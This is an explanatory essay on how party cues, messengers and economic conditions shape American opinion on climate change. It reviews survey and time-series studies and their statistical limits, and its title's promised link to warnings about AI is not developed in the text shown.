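# Party Leaders and Unexpected Messengers: Who Changes Minds on Climate Change, and What It Implies for Warnings About AI

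## How people take political cues

In the United States, most Democrats say that human activity is warming the planet, and most Republicans do not. Political scientists attribute much of this division to *party cues*, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand that people use to form their own opinions. A cue can come from a president, a candidate, a vote in Congress or a line in a party platform. If people adopt opinions from leaders they trust, the choice of speaker may matter a good deal. Climate campaigners have therefore looked for speakers whom skeptics might believe, including Republican politicians, military officers and evangelical Christians. People who warn of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence face a similar choice of speaker.

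### The gap that needs explaining

In the autumn of 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports a national telephone survey of 688 adults before the campaign and 725 after it. Interviewers asked whether the world's temperature had probably been going up over the past 100 years. Before the campaign, 73% of strong Democrats and 68% of strong Republicans said that it had. By the winter the figures were 87% and 69%. The national total rose only from 77% to 79%, so it did not reflect the growing gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

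The groups were small, with 115 strong Democrats and 81 strong Republicans in the first survey and 73 and 89 in the second. The gap between them grew from 5 points to 18, but that increase has a standard error of roughly nine points. The increase is more believable because the gap also widened on three other questions (future warming, limits on pollution by business, and pollution conditions on foreign aid), though the same people answered all four.

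The closest figures for 2026 come from questions with different wording. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports a poll from March 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports a survey of 3,524 adults from the same month.

| Survey | Statement that respondents endorsed | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
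| Krosnick and colleagues, Sept.–Oct. 1997 | Temperature has probably been rising for 100 years | 73% (strong Democrats) | 68% (strong Republicans) | 5 |
| Gallup, 2001 | Warming is due more to human pollution than to natural change | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Same as 2001 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | The effects of global warming have already begun | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Pew Research Center, March 2026 | Earth is warming mostly because of human activity | 75% | 21% | 54 |

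Poll results depend partly on the wording of the question. Gallup asked people to choose between human pollution and natural change as the cause of rising temperatures, and 64% of all adults chose pollution. Pew also let people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure, and only 48% chose human activity. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while Gallup reports independents separately. The 1997 question did not ask about causes, so combining two of Pew's answers gives a closer comparison. Among Republicans, 21% attribute warming to human activity and another 37% to natural patterns, so at least 58% accept that the Earth is getting warmer, compared with 84% of Democrats. By this rough measure, the parties now differ by 26 points on whether warming is happening and by about twice as much on whether people are causing it.

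One research programme kept asking the 1997 question. Its report, *Partisan Views* (Krosnick and MacInnis, 2024), puts the gap between all self-described Democrats and Republicans at 9 points in 1997 and 45 in 2024. The report gives two conflicting 2024 figures for Republicans, 43% and 54%, and the higher one would reduce the gap to about 33 points. Either way, the gap is several times larger than it was in 1997. On Gallup's question about causes, Democrats have risen 18 points since 2001 and Republicans have fallen 24, so an explanation that covers only Republicans is incomplete.

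### Cues, messengers and frames

An *in-party cue* comes from the party a person identifies with, and an *out-party cue* from the party a person opposes. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, recounts how Jim Inhofe, the Republican chairman of the Senate's environment committee, tossed a snowball across the chamber in February 2015 to mock talk of record heat. Republicans who saw this on television received an in-party cue. A Republican who learned in 1997 that President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were championing the Kyoto treaty received an out-party cue, and might have moved away from the treaty because of who supported it. Researchers call this reaction backlash, and Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, hold it partly responsible for Republican skepticism.

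In the 1997 surveys, the share of strong Republicans who expected future warming fell from 66% to 55% between the two interviews. The surveys cannot show whether these respondents were reacting against the other side or following prominent Republicans, who were voicing doubts during the same weeks.

A *messenger* is the person or group that an audience takes to be speaking. Mitt Romney was an unexpected messenger when, as a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, he told a town hall meeting in New Hampshire that he accepted the basic science of climate change, because few people expect that view from a Republican candidate. A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that a message stresses. The 2012 Democratic platform used several frames in one sentence, describing climate change as an economic, environmental and national security catastrophe.

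Messenger and frame are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together. A general who talks about climate change will probably talk about security. If listeners then become more concerned, either the general's military status or the security argument may have persuaded them. Researchers can tell which only by varying the two separately.

### Shortcut or loyalty

Researchers give two accounts of why cues work. In the shortcut account, people rely on cues because most of them know little about an issue and would gain little by learning more. Climate science is difficult and one citizen's opinion changes no policy, so it is reasonable not to study it. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance. Guber cites a 1997 poll in which 38% of respondents, choosing from a list of descriptions, identified the greenhouse effect as an advance in agriculture or a style of architecture.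 People who know this little can still judge policies fairly well by asking what someone with similar values thinks. Out-party cues also help them, because support for a treaty from politicians they usually disagree with is some evidence against it.

The loyalty account treats a party as a social identity, comparable to a religion or an ethnic group. Members want to share the group's opinions and interpret evidence to support them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Dislike of the rival party can have the same effect, even without any attachment to one's own. Geoffrey Cohen's 2003 experiments, in which a party's endorsement outweighed the content of a policy, are often cited as evidence for this view.

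The two accounts differ on how knowledge affects the influence of party cues. If people use cues as substitutes for information, cues should matter less as people learn more about an issue. If cues express belonging, learning more need not weaken them, and well-informed partisans may simply be better at defending the party's line. The accounts also differ on what an unexpected messenger can achieve. A Republican who endorses climate action at some risk to his career gives unusually useful information to someone looking for a shortcut. But he may just look like a bad Republican to someone guarding an identity, and Romney's remark did bring warnings that he was committing political suicide. Both processes can operate in the same person, and a finding that people moved toward their party's position is, by itself, consistent with either.

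### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), offered a model that works with either account. A message changes an opinion only if the person receives it, meaning that he or she encounters and understands it, and then accepts it. In symbols:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance, given reception)

Attention to politics affects both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Attentive people receive more messages, but they also reject more of those from the other party, because they know which side a message comes from and are quicker to notice when it conflicts with their political leanings. Inattentive people would resist those messages too if they recognized the conflict, but they often miss it.

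An example with invented numbers shows what happens when party leaders disagree. Suppose half of every group initially believes that warming is a serious problem. Democratic leaders then say it is, and Republican leaders say it isn't. Attentive people receive 80% of messages, and inattentive people receive 20%. Everyone accepts half of the messages they receive from their own party. Inattentive people accept 40% of the messages they receive from the other party, while attentive people accept 10%.

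| Group (invented numbers) | Believers at start | Doubters won over | Believers lost | Believers at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive Democrats | 50% | 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 | 50 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4 | 51% |
| Inattentive Republicans | 50% | 50 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4 | 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 | 49% |
| Attentive Democrats | 50% | 50 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 | 50 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 4 | 66% |
| Attentive Republicans | 50% | 50 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 4 | 50 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 | 34% |

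Inattentive people in the two parties end up 2 points apart and attentive people 32 points apart, although all of them lived through the same debate. If the leaders of both parties had said that warming was serious, and everyone had accepted half of the messages they received, attentive people in both parties would have risen to 70% and inattentive people to 55%, with no gap between the parties. In this model, attention increases the effect of leaders' messages, whether the leaders agree or disagree with each other.

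People who pay a moderate amount of attention to politics are the most open to the other party's case. In the example, attentive people accept 8% of the other party's messages because they reject most of the ones they hear. Inattentive people also accept 8%, because they miss most of the messages. Someone in between, who hears half of all messages and accepts 30% of those they hear from the other party, accepts 15% of the other party's messages overall.

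Some climate evidence is consistent with the idea that people take cues from party leaders. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people divided by party on the issue only as they acquired information and became familiar with leaders' positions. In Pew's 2026 survey, 63% of Democrats with a high school diploma or less blamed human activity for warming, compared with 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, the share was about one in five at every level of education. The gap between the parties was therefore about 25 points wider among the most educated than among the least, although education is only a rough stand-in for attention to politics.

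The 1997 surveys suggest the opposite. In *American Opinion on Global Warming*, an article in the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook divided strong partisans by how much they said they knew about global warming. Among those who knew little or nothing, the party gap on whether warming was happening grew from 1 point to 20. Among those who claimed at least moderate knowledge, it grew from 9 to 11. The shortcut account would predict this, since people without firm views had the most use for a leader's opinion. The result may also be consistent with Zaller, because television stories on the subject rose from 12 in the three months before the campaign to 224 in the three months after it began, and at that volume even inattentive people receive the message. The evidence is weak, though. Dividing the strong partisans by party and knowledge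 leaves an average of about 40 to 50 people per group, and on the foreign aid question the gap grew by 25 points among the less informed but shrank by 20 among the better informed, which looks a lot like sampling noise.

### Belief, concern, policy support and action

Studies of climate messages use "persuasion" for several different outcomes, and a messenger who changes one often leaves another unchanged. *Belief* is what a person thinks is true, for instance that people are causing global warming. *Concern* is how serious a threat they consider it or how much they worry about it. *Policy support* is whether they favor a particular measure, and *action* is what they do, such as giving money or writing to a legislator.

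Belief in human-caused warming and concern about it differ even within a single poll. In Gallup's 2026 figures, 28% of Republicans attribute warming to human pollution, but only 12% expect it to threaten their way of life and 6% worry about it a great deal. Support for policy can exceed both belief and concern. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), drawing on Pew's March survey, reports that 31% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats want more US climate policy. Support also depends heavily on the policy. In 2024, according to Krosnick and MacInnis, 54% of Republicans favored tax breaks for companies that generate electricity from water, wind and sun, while 6% of Republicans and only half of Democrats favored a higher gasoline tax.

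Clinton's campaign also had mixed results among the public at large, and a researcher who had asked only one question could have reported a success, a failure or no effect. Between the two surveys, the share who would make foreign aid conditional on cutting pollution rose from 71% to 80%, but the share willing to pay more for utilities to reduce pollution fell from 77% to 72%. The share who expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious national problem barely changed, from 33% to 32%.

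Action is the hardest outcome to produce. Before the 1997 campaign, 9% of respondents called global warming extremely important to them personally. Even in that group, only 6% had written to a public official about warming or air pollution since June, compared with 1% of everyone else, and 25% had given money to an organization concerned with it, compared with 7%. Most experiments on messengers measure only what people say in a survey shortly after they read or watch something, not whether they act. Some of those answers may express party loyalty rather than belief.

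## Signals from Congress and the rise and fall of national concern

The gap between the parties widened over decades, but national concern about climate change has also risen and fallen within a few years. The share of Americans who told Gallup they personally worry about it "a great deal" rose from about 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so sampling error would rarely produce a change of more than four or five points. The scientific case for warming also did not weaken after 2007, when concern fell.

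In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) studied what caused national concern about climate change to rise and fall. They used a *time-series study*, which relates changes in opinion over months or years to changes in other measured quantities. They concluded that cues from party leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects.

### Combining differently worded polls

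A study of this kind needs to measure opinion at regular intervals, but no pollster asked the same climate question every few months. Averaging the available polls does not work, because some questions attract more worried answers than others. The political scientist James Stimson wrote a program in the 1980s to deal with this problem. It compares each question only with itself at a different time, as Stimson (2017) explains in *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion*.

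Every question first gets a score for each period in which a pollster asked it. For climate concern the score would be:

score = 100 × concerned answers / (concerned answers + unconcerned answers)

Suppose three questions produced these scores over three quarters. A dash marks a quarter in which nobody asked the question.

| Question (invented numbers) | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
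| A. Do you worry about warming? | 54 | 60 | – |
| B. Is warming a serious threat? | – | 45 | 50 |
| C. Will warming harm you? | 34 | – | 40 |

Concern rises on all three questions, but the plain averages go from 44 to 52.5 and then back to 45. The average falls in autumn only because question A, which gets the most worried answers, drops out.

Stimson's procedure gives the last quarter an arbitrary value of 100 and works backward. Only question B has scores for both summer and autumn. Its summer score was 45/50 = 0.90 of its autumn score, so summer gets 90. Spring has two estimates. Question A's spring score was 54/60 = 0.90 of its summer score, which gives 0.90 × 90 = 81, and question C's was 34/40 = 0.85 of its autumn score, which gives 85. The average is 83. Working forward from spring and rescaling so that autumn is again 100 gives about 83 for spring, 92 for summer and 100 for autumn.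 The two runs differ slightly because each gives more weight to the quarters it starts from, so the program averages them to get 83, 91 and 100.

Because samples are noisy, the program then smooths the series by blending each value with its neighbors, which changes the result most in periods with few polls. It also gives more weight to questions that track the index closely. Since the weights and the index depend on each other, the program recalculates both until they stabilize.

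The index shows whether concern is rising or falling and by how much relative to other periods, but not how many people are concerned. The method is widely used, although critics such as the political scientist Anthony McGann object that it is ad hoc because it does not account for how individuals arrive at their answers. Brulle and his co-authors had limited data on climate change, with 74 surveys for the 36 quarters from 2002 to 2010, or about two per quarter.

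### Five suspected causes

The researchers then tested five possible influences on the index, along with measures of the economy and war. The table draws on their article and on *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a plain-language summary by two of them, Brulle and Jenkins (2012).

| Suspected cause | What the researchers counted | Relation to national concern |
|---|---|---|
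| Extreme weather | Droughts, heat waves, floods and similar extremes | None |
| Scientific information | Articles in scientific journals; major assessment reports; articles in popular science magazines | None for journals, slight increase for the other two |
| Media coverage | Number of climate stories | Higher with more coverage |
| Cues from party leaders | Democratic statements in Congress; Republican roll-call votes | Higher with Democratic statements, lower with Republican anti-environmental votes |
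| Advocacy | Efforts by groups on both sides; Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* | Little, except a rise of about a year after the film |
| Economy and war | Economic conditions; the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan | Lower in the recession and with the wars |

The Democratic statements and Republican votes had the two strongest effects. Together, the predictors explained nearly 80% of the variance in concern, according to State of the Planet's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012).

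Brulle and Jenkins match these results to events. Gore's film appeared in May 2006, and concern rose into early 2007. Republicans then questioned the seriousness of climate change more insistently, and concern declined. Concern rose briefly in 2009 while House Democrats were pushing a climate bill, then fell again when Republicans and conservative groups campaigned against the Senate's version. Republican voting against environmental measures also increased from 2008 and reached its highest recorded level in 2010, according to passages from the original article quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*.

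Hardly anyone follows roll-call votes, so the votes themselves probably did not change many minds. They are probably a proxy for the party's wider stance, which people learned about from the news and from other Republicans. The votes also concerned environmental policy in general, so they are an imperfect measure of what the party was telling people about climate change.

The finding that weather had no effect on national concern needs qualifying. A separate count of major hurricanes reaching the United States was associated with lower concern, which nobody had predicted. The count also overlapped with the other weather measures, so the researchers left it out of their published results. A flood could also raise concern among the people who live through it but barely change the national average.

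### What members of Congress said

Counts of votes and statements do not show what politicians told the public. Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020), in *‘Time to Wake Up’*, collected speeches from the floor of the House and Senate between 1996 and 2015 that mentioned climate change, global warming or greenhouse gas. They excluded speeches with only one mention, which left 2,727 of 5,707. They used a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents, to group the vocabulary into 18 topics. They then read the 50 most typical speeches for each topic to name it.

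The two parties used similar language in 1996 and then diverged. Democrats talked increasingly about extreme weather, public health and clean energy jobs. Republicans focused on energy production, international agreements and cap-and-trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. Republicans also disputed the science, and after 2009 they more often did so by telling stories. In 2010 Representative John Carter of Texas described a round of golf in the 1960s that began at around 90 degrees and ended in a dust storm at 20, then asked whether that climate change had been George W. Bush's fault.

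Guber and colleagues suspect that such stories persuade people more easily than the Democrats' appeals to scientific consensus and are harder to rebut. They base this on earlier research about persuasion, because their own data cover what the speakers said but not how people reacted.

The amount of climate talk in Congress cannot explain the level of public concern. Speeches peaked from 2007 to 2009, and the busiest week was in June 2008, when the Senate debated the Lieberman–Warner cap-and-trade bill. Public concern was already falling by then. Who was talking may explain more. Opponents did most of the talking in that debate, while Democrats kept largely quiet because gasoline cost nearly $4 a gallon and they did not want to be seen raising energy bills.

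After the House passed a similar bill in 2009 and the Senate failed to pass it, Democrats spoke less about climate change, newspapers covered it less and public concern declined. This sequence fits the finding that Democratic statements raise concern, but Democrats may also have spoken less because they saw that voters had lost interest.

A count of speeches can also overstate how much of a party's message reaches anyone. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, gave 139 of the 2,727 speeches, more than any other member. From April 2012, when he began a weekly series, he gave 32% of all climate speeches by Senate Democrats, usually to a nearly empty chamber.

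### From Congress through the news

Few people watch Congress, so most cues from its members reach the public through journalists. This makes it hard to separate the politicians' influence from the media's. Carmichael and Brulle studied this question in a 2017 article in *Environmental Politics*, using 52 quarters of data through the end of 2013.

They used structural equation modeling, which estimates several relationships at once and can follow an influence through an intermediate step. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose one more unit of statements by leaders adds 0.5 units of news coverage, and each unit of coverage adds 0.4 units of concern. Suppose the statements also add 0.3 units of concern by other routes, such as conversations and campaign mail. Then:

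total effect of leaders = 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5

In a regression that includes both statements and coverage, the leaders' estimated effect would be only 0.3, and the other 0.2 would be counted as a media effect. When the path is traced from statements through coverage, the full 0.5 is attributed to the leaders because they caused the coverage.

Carmichael and Brulle found that media coverage affected concern but largely depended on leaders' actions and the economy. The 2012 paper had reached the same conclusion, and the path model supports it more directly. Economic conditions, advocacy campaigns and cues from leaders all influenced concern. Weather also did, although the earlier study had found no such effect. Scientific information had no effect, compared with a minimal one in the earlier study.

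The model's weakness is that the researcher has to assume leaders drive coverage, and the model then estimates only how strongly. If coverage also prompts politicians to speak, the estimate of leaders' influence includes some of the press's influence. Guber and colleagues found signs of this, because congressional attention to climate change responded to news stories and outside events as well as to the bills on the agenda. Carmichael and Brulle caution that their full model probably has too many variables for 52 observations, and that the data are insufficient for firm conclusions about cause.

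### What 36 quarters can support

The same problem is more serious in the 2012 study, which had only 36 quarterly observations. Its predictors explained nearly 80% of the variance, but some of that would be expected by chance. On average, ten predictors made of random numbers would explain about 29% of the variance in 36 unrelated observations (10 divided by 35). That is far below 80%, so chance would be a poor explanation for the result if the quarters really were unrelated.

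But the quarters are related, since people who are worried in March are mostly still worried in June. Stimson's smoothing may add to the resemblance between neighboring quarters, especially with only about two surveys in each. A standard approximation gives a sense of the cost. If concern and a predictor each had a correlation of 0.7 from one quarter to the next (an invented figure), then 36 quarters would hold about as much information on the link between them as 12 unrelated ones:

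36 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 12

Brulle and his co-authors checked whether concern carried over from one quarter to the next by adding the previous quarter's concern to their regressions. In every case, all the other predictors, including the cues from Congress, lost statistical significance. The researchers report this in a note but argue, citing statistical work, that the check is misleading because last quarter's opinion can absorb the effects of other causes when those causes trend over time. The objection is reasonable, but it does not establish that the original estimates are right. Opinion may in fact persist from quarter to quarter, and a model that ignores this can find effects where there are none. The main result therefore depends on a modeling choice that the study has too little data to settle.

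Over the nine years, concern had one large rise and one large fall, with a smaller bump in 2009. In the same period, Gore's film was released, gasoline prices peaked, the financial system nearly collapsed and the presidency changed hands. Almost anything that rose and fell once at about the right time would fit such a series, and dividing the nine years into shorter intervals would not change that.

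Politicians may be following opinion as well as leading it. Members of Congress want to be reelected, and a Democrat has more reason to speak about climate change when voters are worried about it. That would produce the same positive correlation between statements and concern even if the statements persuaded nobody. Guber and colleagues warn that relying heavily on congressional speeches can lead scholars to conclude that politicians drive the whole conversation. Earlier work by McCright and Dunlap, using ten years of Gallup polls, found that divisions in Congress were strongly associated with divisions among the public, but this association also doesn't show whether Congress led the public or followed it.

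The data series built by Brulle, Carmichael and their colleagues end in 2014 or earlier, before either of Donald Trump's presidencies. In March 2026, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, Gallup found concern about climate change near its high point again. If Republican opposition lowers national concern, something must have offset it by then. Democratic leaders may have done so, or the cause may lie outside Congress.

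### The economy as a rival explanation

The recession is the strongest alternative to party leaders as an explanation for the decline in concern. The 2012 paper ranks economic conditions alongside cues from leaders among the largest influences, though summaries that focus on the partisan battle tend to leave this out. According to the economic explanation, people who fear for their jobs worry less about a distant problem and are less willing to believe in one that would be expensive to solve. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal found in 2012 that concern about climate change fell when unemployment rose, and argued that the recession helped explain the decline.

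The dates fit this account only in part. Concern began to slip in late 2007 and dropped sharply in 2008, but the financial collapse didn't come until the autumn of 2008. Concern then recovered for a time in 2009, although unemployment kept rising until October. But the decline in the second half of 2009 coincided with both the Republican campaign against the Senate bill and the recession's highest unemployment rate, 10%, so national data can't separate their effects.

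Local data help with this problem because every part of the country had the same Congress but not the same unemployment rate. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes*, found that people were more likely to deny human-caused climate change if local unemployment had increased or if they felt economically at risk themselves. This held for both Democrats and Republicans. The local unemployment result is more convincing, since people's sense of the economy depends partly on whether their party holds the White House. Party and ideology were still strongly related to belief, and Benegal and Scruggs, in *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, present economic risk as adding to the partisan explanation rather than replacing it.

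Another 2017 article, by Carmichael, Brulle and Joanna Huxster, gives the economy a larger role, at least among Republicans. They applied Stimson's method to each party separately for 2001 to 2014, using 145 polls. Republicans were less concerned when unemployment was high, and Democrats were more concerned when the economy was growing. For Republicans, a model containing only economic conditions and American war deaths explained more of the change in concern than any model based on media coverage, scientific information or weather. They did not test cues from Congress against the economy, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the decline in Republican concern after 2007.

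The economic evidence means that an unknown part of the fall from 41% to 28% would have happened without Republican opposition, so the fall is a poor measure of what that opposition can achieve. I don't think this evidence refutes the idea that party leaders influence public concern.

### One average for two parties

A national index can hide a widening gap between the parties, as the national total did in 1997, and can even hide the parties moving in opposite directions. In 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told Gallup that they worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount. By 2016, the figures were 84% and 40%. The simple average of the two parties fell only from 66.5% to 62%, while the gap grew from 1 point to 44.

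This limits what the 2012 result implies about which voters respond to which party. Republican votes may have lowered national concern by persuading Republicans, or by convincing some independents that the issue was still in dispute. Democratic statements may have raised concern among Democrats without affecting Republicans. They may even have made Republicans less concerned, as long as concern rose more among everyone else than it fell among Republicans.

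Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster's separate indexes show the parties responding differently to the same coverage. When *The New York Times* ran more climate stories, Democrats became more concerned and Republicans did not change. More coverage on the public broadcaster PBS coincided with higher concern among Democrats and lower concern among Republicans. When the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh gave climate change more airtime, Democrats became more concerned and Republicans less concerned. More coverage on CNN and the main broadcast networks, however, coincided with higher concern among Republicans. The researchers suggest that Republicans may have regarded those outlets as less partisan, which would leave some room for sources outside the party to persuade them.

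These results are suggestive, but they have the same weaknesses as before and one more. Converting the series to quarter-to-quarter changes left the researchers with only 54 observations, too few to put all the influences into one model. They ran several small models instead, and with that many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. Some findings are hard to believe. For example, Republicans became less concerned when more of the country had extreme weather, while Democrats did not respond to it. Three studies with overlapping authors and the same method of measuring opinion have now produced three different results for weather.

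None of the party-specific models included statements or votes in Congress, so they cannot show whether Republicans were following their own leaders or reacting against Democratic ones. Merkley and Stecula's analysis of news coverage suggests they were reacting against Democratic leaders.

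## Why Democratic leaders' support may have raised Republican skepticism

News about climate change reaches Republicans too, and much of it features Democrats calling for action. Merkley and Stecula argue that this coverage made Republicans more skeptical. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, has said that he dismissed climate change for years because Al Gore was for it. Merkley and Stecula looked for the same reaction among Republican voters, first by comparing polls with newspaper coverage over time and then by running an experiment.

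### Measuring skepticism and party cues

Merkley and Stecula first built an index of climate skepticism from nearly 200 polls, using Stimson's method. It resembles the index of concern that Brulle and his co-authors used in 2012, except that a higher value means more doubt that warming is happening, that humans are causing it or that it is serious. One version is quarterly and covers 2001 to 2014, and the other is yearly and covers 1986 to 2014. They also tracked skepticism among Republicans separately, which the 2012 study did not do for concern.

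The researchers measured the cues by using a computer program to find messages from politicians of either party in two newspapers' climate coverage. Of the articles with Democratic messages, 97% supported the scientific consensus. Some Republicans accepted the consensus and others disputed it, so the researchers had to separate supportive Republican cues from hostile ones.

This difference is central to their argument. A Republican reader who wanted to follow his own party would have had trouble working out its position from these articles, but the Democratic position was obvious, and a reader who distrusted Democrats could take the opposite side. *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), an earlier article by the same two researchers, found that Democratic messages were more common and more consistent than Republican ones in American news coverage of climate change.

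### Which came first

If Democratic cues and Republican skepticism rise together, either could be causing the other. Merkley and Stecula used a Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict another. The first step is to predict this quarter's skepticism from earlier skepticism alone. The second step adds earlier Democratic cues. With one past quarter, the equation is:

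skepticism now = a + b × (skepticism last quarter) + c × (Democratic cues last quarter) + error

If the cues are irrelevant, c should be close to zero and the predictions should hardly improve. The test's p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this large if the cues had no predictive value.

Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic cues predicted Republican skepticism (p of about 0.03), but skepticism did not significantly predict Democratic cues (p = 0.86). So Democratic messages tended to come before rises in Republican skepticism, and there was no sign that Democrats were responding to earlier changes in skepticism.

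This design avoids two weaknesses of the 2012 study. It accounts for past opinion from the start, and the reverse test checks whether politicians merely follow Republican opinion. Democratic politicians may still have been following their own voters.

But Democratic cues could precede Republican skepticism, and help predict it, without causing it. For example, a new climate bill could put Democrats in the news in spring and provoke a campaign by its opponents in summer. If that campaign made Republicans more skeptical, their skepticism would follow the Democratic cues even if every Republican had ignored those cues.

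The p-values also call for some caution. Four independent tests on unrelated series have about a one in nine chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or less. The p-value of 0.86 means that the researchers did not detect an influence of skepticism on Democrats, but with only 54 quarters of data, they could have missed one.

### How large the association was

A 10-point rise in Democratic cues went with an increase of 0.3 standard deviations in Republican skepticism, and the same rise in hostile Republican cues went with an increase of 0.4. The standard deviation measures how much the skepticism index varied over time. If we ranked 100 quarters from least to most skeptical, an increase of 0.3 would move a quarter from the middle to about 62nd place, and 0.4 would move it to about 66th. We can't tell from these figures how many Republicans changed their minds. If the index varied little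 over the period, 0.3 standard deviations could amount to a point or two in a poll.

Point for point, hostile cues from Republicans were at least as strongly associated with skepticism as cues from Democrats, though the difference of 0.1 means little because both estimates are uncertain. Republicans seem to have followed their own leaders as well as reacting against the other side, although the study is known for its finding about backlash.

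Democratic cues could still have raised Republican skepticism more in total, because they were more common. Suppose that over some period Democratic cues rose by 20 points and hostile Republican cues by 5 (invented figures). At the estimated rates, the Democratic cues would account for 0.6 standard deviations of added skepticism and the Republican cues for 0.2.

### The 2019 experiment

To get stronger evidence of causation, Merkley and Stecula ran a survey experiment in 2019 with 2,970 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. They randomly assigned participants to six conditions with different party cues and measured their skepticism on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the main results for strong Republicans.

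| Party cue | Change in skepticism among strong Republicans |
|---|---|
| Democrats support the climate consensus | +0.06 |
| Republicans dispute it | +0.06 |
| Both of these cues together | +0.09 |
| Republicans support the consensus | No reduction |

The first row is the study's best evidence for backlash, because random assignment rules out recessions, climate bills and talk radio as explanations. The effect is small. Each step on the five-answer question is worth 0.25, so a change of 0.06 is equivalent to about one in four strong Republicans moving one step toward doubt. A small effect from one exposure may still matter if people see similar messages for 20 years. But it may fade within days, or people may stop reacting once they know where each party stands.

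The separate effects of the two cues add up to 0.12, but the cues had a smaller effect when combined. That makes sense if both gave people the same information. A strong Republican who reads that Democrats support the consensus may infer that his own party doesn't, and adjust his answer to match. He could do this without disliking Democrats. The experiment shows that Democratic cues can increase skepticism, but either inference or dislike could explain the result.

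A third possibility is that Republicans may become more skeptical because they dislike the climate policies Democrats support, whoever proposes them. Democratic politicians usually talk about climate change to promote a policy, such as a tax or a limit on emissions. In 2014, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed that people who dislike the proposed solution to a problem become less willing to believe in the problem, which they called solution aversion.

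The sample is another reason for caution. Mechanical Turk participants choose to take part and don't represent the country, and the Republicans among them may differ from other Republicans. There may also have been too few strong Republicans to measure the effect precisely. Each condition averaged about 495 people. If 15% were strong Republicans (an assumption), a simple comparison would involve about 75 in each group. With a typical spread of answers, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 0.04, so an effect of 0.06 would be hard to tell from chance. A statistical model that uses all participants can be more precise, but probably not enough to make the exact figures reliable.

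The last row of the table shows that supportive cues from Republican politicians did not lower Republicans' skepticism, as they should have if Republicans simply adopted those politicians' views. This is discouraging for campaigners who want to recruit Republican speakers. People may discount a politician who appears to have broken with the party, especially when they already know its usual position.

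A researcher writing on the climate science blog RealClimate (2016) describes a similar problem in another experiment. Republicans read a paragraph that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or preparation for natural disasters, and ended with a call for action. The experimenter attributed the paragraph to a fictional former Republican congressman or a fictional Democrat. Such messages could backfire, making Republicans less willing to act themselves and more certain of their dislike of the issue.

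### Can Democrats raise both concern and skepticism?

Brulle and his co-authors found that Democratic statements were associated with greater national concern about climate change, while Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic cues were associated with greater Republican skepticism. The studies differ in almost every respect, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Brulle and co-authors | Merkley and Stecula |
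|---|---|---|
| Opinion measured | Concern | Skepticism |
| Population | All adults | All adults, and Republicans separately |
| Democratic cues | Statements in Congress | Messages in two newspapers |
| Republican cues | Votes on environmental bills | Messages in two newspapers, hostile or supportive |
| Main period | 36 quarters, 2002–2010 | 54 quarters, 2001–2014 |

The most important difference is the population. Suppose the public is 35% Democrats, 35% independents and 30% Republicans, and a burst of Democratic statements raises concern by 6 points among Democrats and 3 among independents but lowers it by 4 among Republicans (invented figures). Then:

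national change = (0.35 × 6) + (0.35 × 3) − (0.30 × 4) ≈ +2 points

Both studies would be right, since the same speech by a Democratic politician could raise national concern and drive Republicans away.

This may not explain everything, since Merkley and Stecula link party cues to skepticism among the whole public, not just Republicans. The difference between concern and skepticism could explain the rest. For example, 30 people in 100 might worry a great deal about climate change, while 30 think the news exaggerates it and 40 do neither. After a loud political argument, the numbers could be 35, 35 and 30. Indexes of worry and doubt would both rise because more people would hold a firm view.

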